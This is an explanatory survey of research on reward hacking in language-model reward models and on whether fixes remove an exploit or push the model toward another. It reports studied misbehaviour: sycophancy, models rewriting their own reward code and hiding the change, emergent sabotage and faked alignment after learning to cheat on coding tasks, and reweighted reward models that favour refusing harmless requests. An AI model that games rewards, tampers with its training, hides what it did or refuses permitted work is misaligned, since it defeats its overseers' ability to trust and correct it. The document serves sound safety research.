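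CROME, the method introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava et al., 2025), starts by using a language model to identify the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy. The language model then rewrites answers to make one of those qualities better or worse, and the reward model learns to detect these changes. The reward model also trains on ties, which are pairs of answers that differ mainly in other ways. CROME raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 points, with gains in safety and reasoning. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of how individual style features affect the reward, so a preference for confident wording could have grown unnoticed.

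*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method for length, formatting and sycophancy, though it does need a label for each bias. Training penalizes the mutual information between the reward model's preferences and the labeled feature, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Correlation can miss such a link. If scores rise with length up to 300 words and then fall just as steeply, the correlation may be zero even though length still affects the score. The paper reports less of each targeted bias and better results on general benchmarks, including math and chat. These benchmarks can show whether the model has lost ability, but they don't test for new exploits.

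### Training on ties

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) rely only on ties. They add pairs of equally good answers that differ in irrelevant features, and pick the winner of each pair at random. Suppose a model scores the longer of two equally good answers 2 points higher. It gives that answer an 88 percent chance of winning, but the answer wins only half the time, so the average training loss is 1.13. Scoring the two answers equally would lower the loss to 0.69, so training pushes the scores together. Collecting more ordinary comparisons wouldn't have this effect, because longer answers would still win more often in those.

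The researchers tested the method by training a language model to choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, were only correlated with better hotels in the training data. When the test reversed that correlation, the model chose correctly 64.2 percent of the time after ordinary training and 86.7 percent after tie training. When the correlation stayed the same, it scored about 92 percent after either kind of training.

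This counts against displacement. The test reversed all the irrelevant details together, so accuracy would have stayed low if the model had only switched from one detail to another. But the researchers knew which details were irrelevant and made ties that differed in those details. Developers of real chatbots may make ties only for the exploits they have noticed.

Moya and colleagues' formula for a simplified model shows what could happen then. Suppose that winning answers are on average 0.3 units longer than losing ones and 0.15 units more confident. Each difference has a mean square of 1, the average product of the two is 0.5, and β is 2. Ordinary training then gives length a weight of 0.30 and confidence a weight of zero, because length already explains why confident answers win more often. The table shows the weights after adding one tie for every ordinary comparison.

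| Ties added | Weight on length | Weight on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Differing only in length | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Differing in both, independently | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Differing in both, linked as in the ordinary data | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Ties that differ only in length more than halve the weight on length, but confidence then partly substitutes for it. Ties that differ in both length and confidence also shift a little weight to confidence, unless the two features vary together in the ties as they do in ordinary comparisons. Moya and colleagues guarantee that the combined size of the irrelevant weights shrinks, but an individual weight can still grow.

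Tie training also requires someone to decide which answers are equally good. In a comment on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, a reader pointed out that developers can't observe quality directly and have only a careful judgment of it. According to the reply, tie training can't improve on that judgment. But it can still reduce reliance on features that fool a hasty judge, and on any other irrelevant features that differ within the pairs.

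*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, found that some ties are much more useful than others. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally, and a single tie can increase reliance on irrelevant features. The researchers therefore chose the ties on which the model's two scores differed most. On another version of the hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1 percent accuracy under reversed tendencies, compared with 74.6 percent for 500 random ones. In a second task, where the misleading feature was the number of emojis, the figures were 68.4 and 59.3 percent. Neither paper checked for features beyond those the researchers built into the task.

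### Reweighting comparisons by their measured effect

*Patterning in Practice* keeps the existing comparisons and changes how much each one counts. The team trained an ordinary reward model on about 74,500 comparisons, then sampled many slightly altered versions of it. They recorded how well each version did on the training comparisons and on RM-Bench's easy, same-style and hard pairs. If the versions that fit a certain comparison better also tend to do better on hard pairs, giving that comparison more weight should help with hard pairs. The team calls this effect a susceptibility:

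susceptibility = −covariance(loss on the benchmark pairs, loss on the comparison − average training loss)

A negative value means giving a comparison more weight should lower the benchmark loss. The researchers used these values to calculate weights meant to improve accuracy on hard pairs, where style is misleading, and reduce it on easy pairs, where style points to the right answer. About 5 percent of the weights were negative, and the researchers swapped the winner and loser in those comparisons. They then trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

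Accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 percent on hard pairs and fell from 87.6 to 73.6 percent on easy pairs, as one would expect if the model relied less on style. The RM-Bench average barely changed, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points. Among hard pairs, accuracy rose from 29.9 to 65.9 percent on chat but stayed at about 29 percent on programming.

The weights favored comparisons in which the winner was shorter, but weights based on length alone did far worse, so the method did more than correct for length. It doesn't seem to have targeted formatting separately, since among answers of similar length, the weights had almost no relation to bullets, headings or numbered lists.

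The reweighting also reduced the reward model's accuracy on easy pairs from 96.3 to 52.2 percent for safety prompts that a model should answer. In these pairs, the correct response is a full answer and the wrong one is often a brief refusal, so a reward model that discounts length too heavily may prefer the refusal. The team traced most of the damage to a small class of training comparisons in which a short refusal was the rejected response, and confirmed this explanation with a further training run. This looks like overcorrection, but it gives a policy a new exploit, because refusing would sometimes earn a higher score.

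The team found this fault by breaking the results down by prompt type; the overall average had changed by only 0.4 points. They then set separate targets for each type. Accuracy on hard pairs rose by 10.2 points and the RM-Bench average by 1.7, but the RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3. The targets also came from RM-Bench, so it is not an independent test. None of these figures isolates confident tone or flattery, and they describe reward models, not policies trained with them.

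### One detector for two exploits

Ensembles were only a comparison in Beigi and colleagues' work. In their own method, a policy called the Hacker learns to earn high scores from a fixed reward model by exploiting it, and a small classifier called the Auditor learns to recognize the exploits. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations instead of the text. The Hacker loses points for answers the Auditor flags, so it keeps finding exploits that the Auditor misses, and the Auditor then trains on those. Afterward, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on

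new score = score × (Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

With γ at 2 or 3, genuine high-scoring answers kept about 80 percent of their score, while exploits kept 5 to 7 percent. Sycophancy in the Llama 2 model fell to 39.1 percent, close to the starting model's 36.2 percent. Helpfulness was 76.8, almost the same as without a defense.

The researchers also plotted the reward model's activations for exploitative answers. Sycophantic and long-winded answers occupied nearly the same region, and code-gaming answers were nearby but separate. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy detected length exploits with an AUROC of 0.77, and one trained only on length detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.75. Both did little better than chance on code gaming, at 0.58 and 0.55.

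The next table shows Beigi and colleagues' results for each Auditor in all three settings. The numbers without an Auditor differ slightly from those above because they come from an earlier set of runs.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Mean answer length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
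| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |

An Auditor trained only on verbosity exploits reduced sycophancy by 30 points, nearly as much as the one trained on sycophancy. This is the most direct evidence that a fix for one exploit can also work on another.

Some of the effect is probably due to weaker optimization. The code-gaming Auditor was poor at detecting the other two exploits, with AUROCs of about 0.6, but sycophancy and length still fell. Those reductions are about as large as a KL penalty achieved in the same runs, at 58.3 percent and 268 tokens. The sycophancy and length Auditors did much better than that on each other's exploits, so shared features in the reward model presumably account for the rest.

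Training the Hacker also had effects beyond the exploit it was rewarded for. The table gives the rate of each exploit after training on only one exploit.

| Hacker trained on | Sycophancy | Length exploits | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.2% | 8.1% | 4.2% |
| Sycophancy | 72.4% | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| Length | 41.8% | 52.3% | 22.6% |
| Code gaming | 58.7% | 31.4% | 61.3% |

If two exploits earn their reward through the same features of the reward model, removing the reward for those features should reduce both. The plot and the detectors suggest that sycophancy and long-windedness are such a pair. But even when two exploits increase together, a fix for one may not reduce the other. A length penalty lowers the score of longer responses but leaves the shared features in place, so a policy could still earn their reward with short flattery. The Auditor penalizes the features themselves,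 so its results may not carry over to simpler patches.

The Hacker's results also fit the plot poorly. Training on length raised sycophancy by less than 6 points, while training on code gaming raised it by more than 22, even though code gaming is plotted farther from sycophancy. The plotting method, t-SNE, reduces thousands of dimensions to two and can distort distances. Since the researchers measured only these three exploits, a policy could have moved to a fourth that the Auditor doesn't detect.

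### Training away early cheating

A fix might also spread because a model that has learned to cheat on one task may be more likely to cheat on others, so unlearning the first kind of cheating could reduce the rest. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues tested this by training a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from echoing a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to a copy of its own training code, including the part that set its reward.

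The model had never trained on that last task, but it rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, about one in 730, and tried to hide the change in seven of those 45. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials. Training away the sycophancy from the early stages substantially reduced reward tampering, but it remained more common than in the helpful-only model. Training for general harmlessness made no significant difference.

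Tampering did not increase, although it should have if patching visible exploits always pushed models toward hidden ones. But training never rewarded tampering, so there was no pressure toward it after the patch. The experiment shows that unlearning one kind of cheating can weaken another, but not that it would do so while the other was still rewarded. The setup was also artificial, because the researchers told the model that it was in training and that nobody would read the scratchpad where it planned.

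MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a limit to this kind of spread in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real Anthropic programming environments where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and try to sabotage code. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the misbehavior persisted when it used tools to carry out tasks as an agent.

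A developer who tested only chat would have thought the fix had worked. The misbehavior on agentic tasks began before the safety training, so the fix had failed to spread to those tasks rather than pushing the misbehavior into them. The safety data in Williams and colleagues' therapy setting had a similarly narrow effect.

Three remedies did work. The first was to prevent the cheating, so the model never learned it. The second was to make the safety training more varied, so it covered more than chat. The third, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat on the programming tasks, but the cheating no longer led to sabotage and the other misbehavior.

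## What a test must measure to tell removal from displacement

Most of the studies so far checked whether a patch reduced its target, but few measured what else changed in the trained policy. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that developers can tell removal from displacement and overcorrection by comparing the answers of policies trained with and without the patch, but only for the features they measure. Scores on a fixed set of answers can't separate these outcomes.

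### Defining the outcomes

The framework starts with a list of features, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. Developers take the audit data, a fixed set of answers, and fit the reward model's scores as a weighted sum of these features. A single-feature patch is any change to the reward that brings one feature's weight closer to zero. In the simplest version,

new score = score − (weight on length) × length

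The patch sets the weight on length to exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. A developer who refits the weights on the same audit data will therefore always find that the patch worked.

The outcome depends on the policy, so the framework compares the best possible policies under the original and patched rewards, with the same starting model and KL penalty. The change in an off-target feature is its average in the patched-reward policy's answers minus its average in the original-reward policy's answers. The framework calculates the change in true quality the same way.

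| True quality | No other exploit changes | Another exploit changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

### Why audit data can't settle the question

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on audit data can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if developers know the true quality of every audit answer. Their proof is an example in which the same patch, checked on the same audit data, leads to each of the four outcomes with a different starting model.

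In the example, answers vary in length, confidence and quality, and the reward model gives one point per unit of each. In the audit data, the three features are unrelated. The patch removes the reward for length. The starting models differ only in how length correlates with the other two features in their own answers. The table uses a KL strength of 1, and the arrows run from the policy trained without the patch to the one trained with it.

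| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Average confidence | Average quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Success |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Contaminated success |
| +0.5 | +0.1 | 1.5 → 1.0 | 1.1 → 1.0 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |

Rewarding length lowered quality with the first starting model, because its longer answers tend to be worse. The last model's longer answers tend to be better, so the patch removes a reward that was improving quality. In the audit data, longer answers tend to be neither worse nor better.

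All four patched policies have the same average confidence and quality. A developer who tested only the patched policy would learn no more than one who looked only at the audit data, because the outcomes differ in what the policy would have done without the patch.

The row labeled harmful substitution is an odd example of displacement because confidence falls, but the theorem doesn't depend on that fall. If the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5 instead, confidence rises from 0.5 to 1.0, quality still falls from 1.1 to 1.0, and the audit data stay the same.

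The proof depends on the audit data coming from somewhere other than the starting model. If the data are the starting model's own answers and the developer knows β, the developer can weight each answer by e^(score/β), rescale the weights for each prompt, and estimate both policies' averages without any training. This method fails when the optimized policy favors answers that the starting model rarely writes. The manipulative framing in the earlier example appeared in one answer in a million. At a low enough KL strength, the best policy uses it almost every time, but a sample of 10,000 answers has only a 1 percent chance of containing it.

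The choice of audit data can also change the patch. In one of the team's simulations, the reward falls slightly with length among very short answers, then rises more and more steeply. When the audit uses answers of average length, longer ones score higher, so the patch subtracts 1 point per unit of length. When it uses very short answers, longer ones score lower, so the same procedure adds 1.4 points per unit. Starting from the same model, true quality fell by 0.10 with the first patch and rose by 0.14 with the second.

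Audit scores can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Xueru Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise, then optimized policies against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with policy performance of 0.75 under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. A better audit score usually meant a better policy, but reward models with similar accuracy still led to substantially different results. The theorem rules out certainty but doesn't estimate how often audit scores mislead.

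### Measuring the trained policies

By the companion theorem, developers can always place the patch in the table of outcomes if they measure the averages of true quality and every listed feature in the answers of both policies. The proof is short because those averages define the outcomes. In practice, developers can use the theorem as a list of what to collect.

Measurements are noisy, so Lamparth and colleagues by default count a change only if it exceeds a margin of roughly two standard errors at the usual 5 percent level. They don't correct for testing many features at once, because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a substitution. With ten independent off-target features, a patch that affects none of them has a 40 percent chance of appearing to change at least one.

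The opposite mistake, missing a real displacement, is more worrying for users. A small experiment has wide margins of error, so it can fail to detect a harmful change that a patch caused. In the length-penalty experiment, each sycophancy rate was uncertain by about six percentage points, so the difference between two rates was uncertain by more than eight. It would be safer to decide in advance how large a change would matter and call a feature unchanged only if the whole confidence interval for the change falls within that limit.

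### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues applied the framework to 30 published methods for correcting rewards, preference data or training objectives, and found that none came with the evidence needed to certify success.

| Evidence on the optimized policy | Number of methods |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but without the needed off-target measurements | 12 |
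| No measurement that isolates the patch's effect on quality | 13 |

The first group is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. For two of the five cases, Huang and colleagues' fitted curve and the projection from *One Bias After Another*, the evidence of failure comes from the survey team's own best-of-64 tests. In those tests, the projection improved the selected answers with four of five reward models. The policy trained with Singhal and colleagues' data balancing won 44 percent of comparisons with an ordinarily trained policy on dialogue, but 57 percent on technical questions. Park and colleagues' penalty clearly lowered the win rate at only one setting of β. Nobody measured enough off-target features in any of the five cases to distinguish overcorrection from displacement.

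Several of the 12 methods with gains have good evidence of improvement. One trains a small extra model to absorb the reward for length, then discards that model before training the policy. Human judges and two kinds of automated judge all preferred the resulting policy, and its answers were shorter in all six configurations. These results don't show whether the policy also became more confident or more flattering.

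CROME, which trains a reward model on rewritten answers, is one of the few methods for which researchers reported a feature other than length. It raised the length-controlled win rate from 52.4 to 59.9 percent. In best-of-N selection, the policy also refused harmless requests more often than with the uncorrected reward model, by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points at every N. That is probably a good trade for the gain in quality, but developers can judge it only because the researchers reported the refusals. Researchers did not measure how confident the policy's answers were for any of the 30 methods.

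Most of the 13 undetermined methods lack a suitable measure of quality. Papadatos and Freedman, for example, subtracted a sycophancy score from the reward. With one reward model, sampling more candidate responses made the selected feedback more flattering before the patch and less flattering after it, but they didn't report whether the feedback was any good. *Patterning in Practice* reports reward-model benchmarks but no policy training.

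Researchers would need the same off-target measurements to show that a patch displaced an exploit as to show that it didn't, so a lack of evidence that a patch succeeded is not evidence of displacement. The survey would have had the same results if all 12 methods with reported gains had removed their exploits without displacing them. It therefore can't support an estimate of how common displacement is.

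The survey team also classified the papers itself, including one that three of its members co-wrote. The survey leaves out some relevant experiments. In one of them, a filter moved a booking assistant from lying to steering, and the researchers did measure a behavior that the filter wasn't catching.

### Problems with the framework

The framework counts any change in another exploit as redirection, even a fall. When Beigi and colleagues trained a detector only on length exploits, it also reduced sycophancy by 30 points. Most developers would welcome that, but under these definitions it is at best a contaminated success, and it would be a substitution if quality had stayed the same. Developers can fix this by stating beforehand which direction of change would be harmful for each feature.

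A more serious problem is that the framework needs a measure of true quality, and preference training exists because nobody has a formula for that. Researchers have to use a stand-in, and their choice can determine the result. In the length-penalty experiment, accuracy held steady on multiple-choice questions but fell on open trivia questions, so the substitution counts as neutral by the first measure and harmful by the second.

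A language model judge doesn't solve the problem if it shares the reward model's weaknesses. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a weak model checked answers against a list of criteria during training. A stronger panel of judges rejected 39 percent of the criteria that the weak model newly marked as met early in training, and 65 percent by the end. A developer who trusted the weak model would have increasingly overestimated the improvement as training went on.

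The framework's definition of an exploit also limits what it can detect. A feature counts as an exploit only if, among answers that match on everything else, having more of it doesn't make them better on average. Length usually doesn't count, because longer answers can contain more information. If a patch against flattery led a policy to pad its answers, the framework might not count the padding as redirection. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this and call the framework conservative, since it will miss some displacement.

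Averages also hide changes that affect few users, such as the 2 percent who were exploitable in Williams and colleagues' therapy setting. Developers who expect this kind of harm have to measure the affected group separately.

Features that nobody listed are the hardest problem, because Adler worried about flattery too subtle for the checkers to notice. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a good result can show only that no listed feature grew. Automated searches can make the list longer. *RewardExplainer*, for instance, generates explanations for a reward model's choices and keeps those that seem unrelated to the substance of an answer. But such searches find faults in the reward model that a policy may never learn to exploit, so developers still have to check the policy's answers for each one.

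Results also depend on how researchers measure each feature. In the abstract listed for ICML 2026, Lamparth and colleagues reported a link between length and sycophancy that reversed when people and language-model judges disagreed. The revised paper no longer makes this claim, and it finds a reliable link with only one of its two measures of sycophancy. Two teams could follow the framework correctly and reach opposite conclusions about sycophancy because they used different measures.

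### Experiments that come closer

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) includes the comparison that the surveyed papers lack. The researchers trained a model on a reward with three known loopholes. When the exploit rate reached about 40 percent, they copied the model and continued training each copy on a different reward. Three of these rewards each kept the ordinary tests but closed two of the three loopholes. In each case, the model shifted to the loophole that was still open, although nobody had told it about the change.

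This is strong evidence that displacement can happen. All the copies started from the same model, and the researchers measured the untargeted exploit in the model's own behavior. But they deliberately left a known loophole open, and the reward relied on tests instead of human preferences, so the result can't show how often patching an ordinary reward model leaves another exploit that the model can find and that earns as much reward.

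Training another copy on the correct reward, which closed every gap, reduced exploitation to 3 percent within 80 steps. But when the researchers restored the faulty reward, the exploit rate climbed to 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps for the original model. A policy that behaves well after a patch may therefore return quickly to an old exploit if a later change to the reward favors it again.

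*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows why developers should vary a patch's strength. The reward came from a frozen model that scored answers and favored short ones. The researchers trained policies with four strengths of correction for this bias, and average answer length changed by −35, −4, +13 and +34 percent, from weakest to strongest. They regard both shortening and lengthening as exploitation, since neither makes an answer more correct. A developer who compared only the uncorrected and fully corrected runs would have seen one bias replaced by its opposite, and might have given up on a correction that nearly worked at a lower strength.

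The evidence for removal has also improved. *BiasReducer* edited a reward model and tested it with two starting models from different families, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. Compared with the original, the edited reward model reduced both wordiness and sycophancy while preserving answer quality, so at least between these two exploits, reducing one did not increase the other.

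### A short protocol

Lamparth and colleagues turn their theorems into a long set of recommendations. A shorter version, which also covers the direction of each change and the problem of weak tests, could look like this:

1. Before training, list the off-target features. For each one, state which direction would be harmful and how large a change would matter.
2. Choose two starting models from different families. Optimize each against the original reward and the patched reward with otherwise identical settings, using best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement learning run.
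3. On new prompts, measure length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the answers of the starting model and both policies. Check correctness with something other than the reward model, such as reference answers.
4. Report how widely the reward scores vary before and after the patch, and how far each policy moves from its starting model.
5. Repeat every training run with several random seeds and give a confidence interval for each change.
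6. If quality falls, repeat the test with the patch at partial strength.

A test needs at least two starting models because the same patch can succeed with one and fail with another. The starting model's own results also help identify failed training runs. For example, when Kim and colleagues tested *ODIN*'s two-headed reward model, the policy trained with it had a length-controlled win rate of 12.2 percent, compared with 19.0 percent for the policy trained without it. The starting model scored 17.0 percent, so the lower score may reflect a failed training run rather than a flaw in the correction.

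A patch can reduce exploits just by shrinking the variation in scores, which weakens optimization. For example, halving every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty. Comparing policies trained with and without the patch at the same distance from the starting model shows whether exploits shrank only for this reason.

The partial-strength test helps explain an overcorrection. If a weaker version of the patch improves quality, the original was too strong. If no strength helps, the patch is probably removing something useful. The length-penalty experiment included a rough version of this test, with one penalty half the size of the other. The lighter penalty hurt trivia accuracy less but did not improve it.

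That experiment covered all four measurements in the third step, but it used only one starting model, so it falls short of the team's own recommendations. Meeting them would not take much more compute. Two starting models, two rewards and four seeds make 16 training runs, and Lamparth and colleagues did 12 on hardware no larger than a single rented graphics processor. Best-of-N selection takes even less compute because it needs no training.
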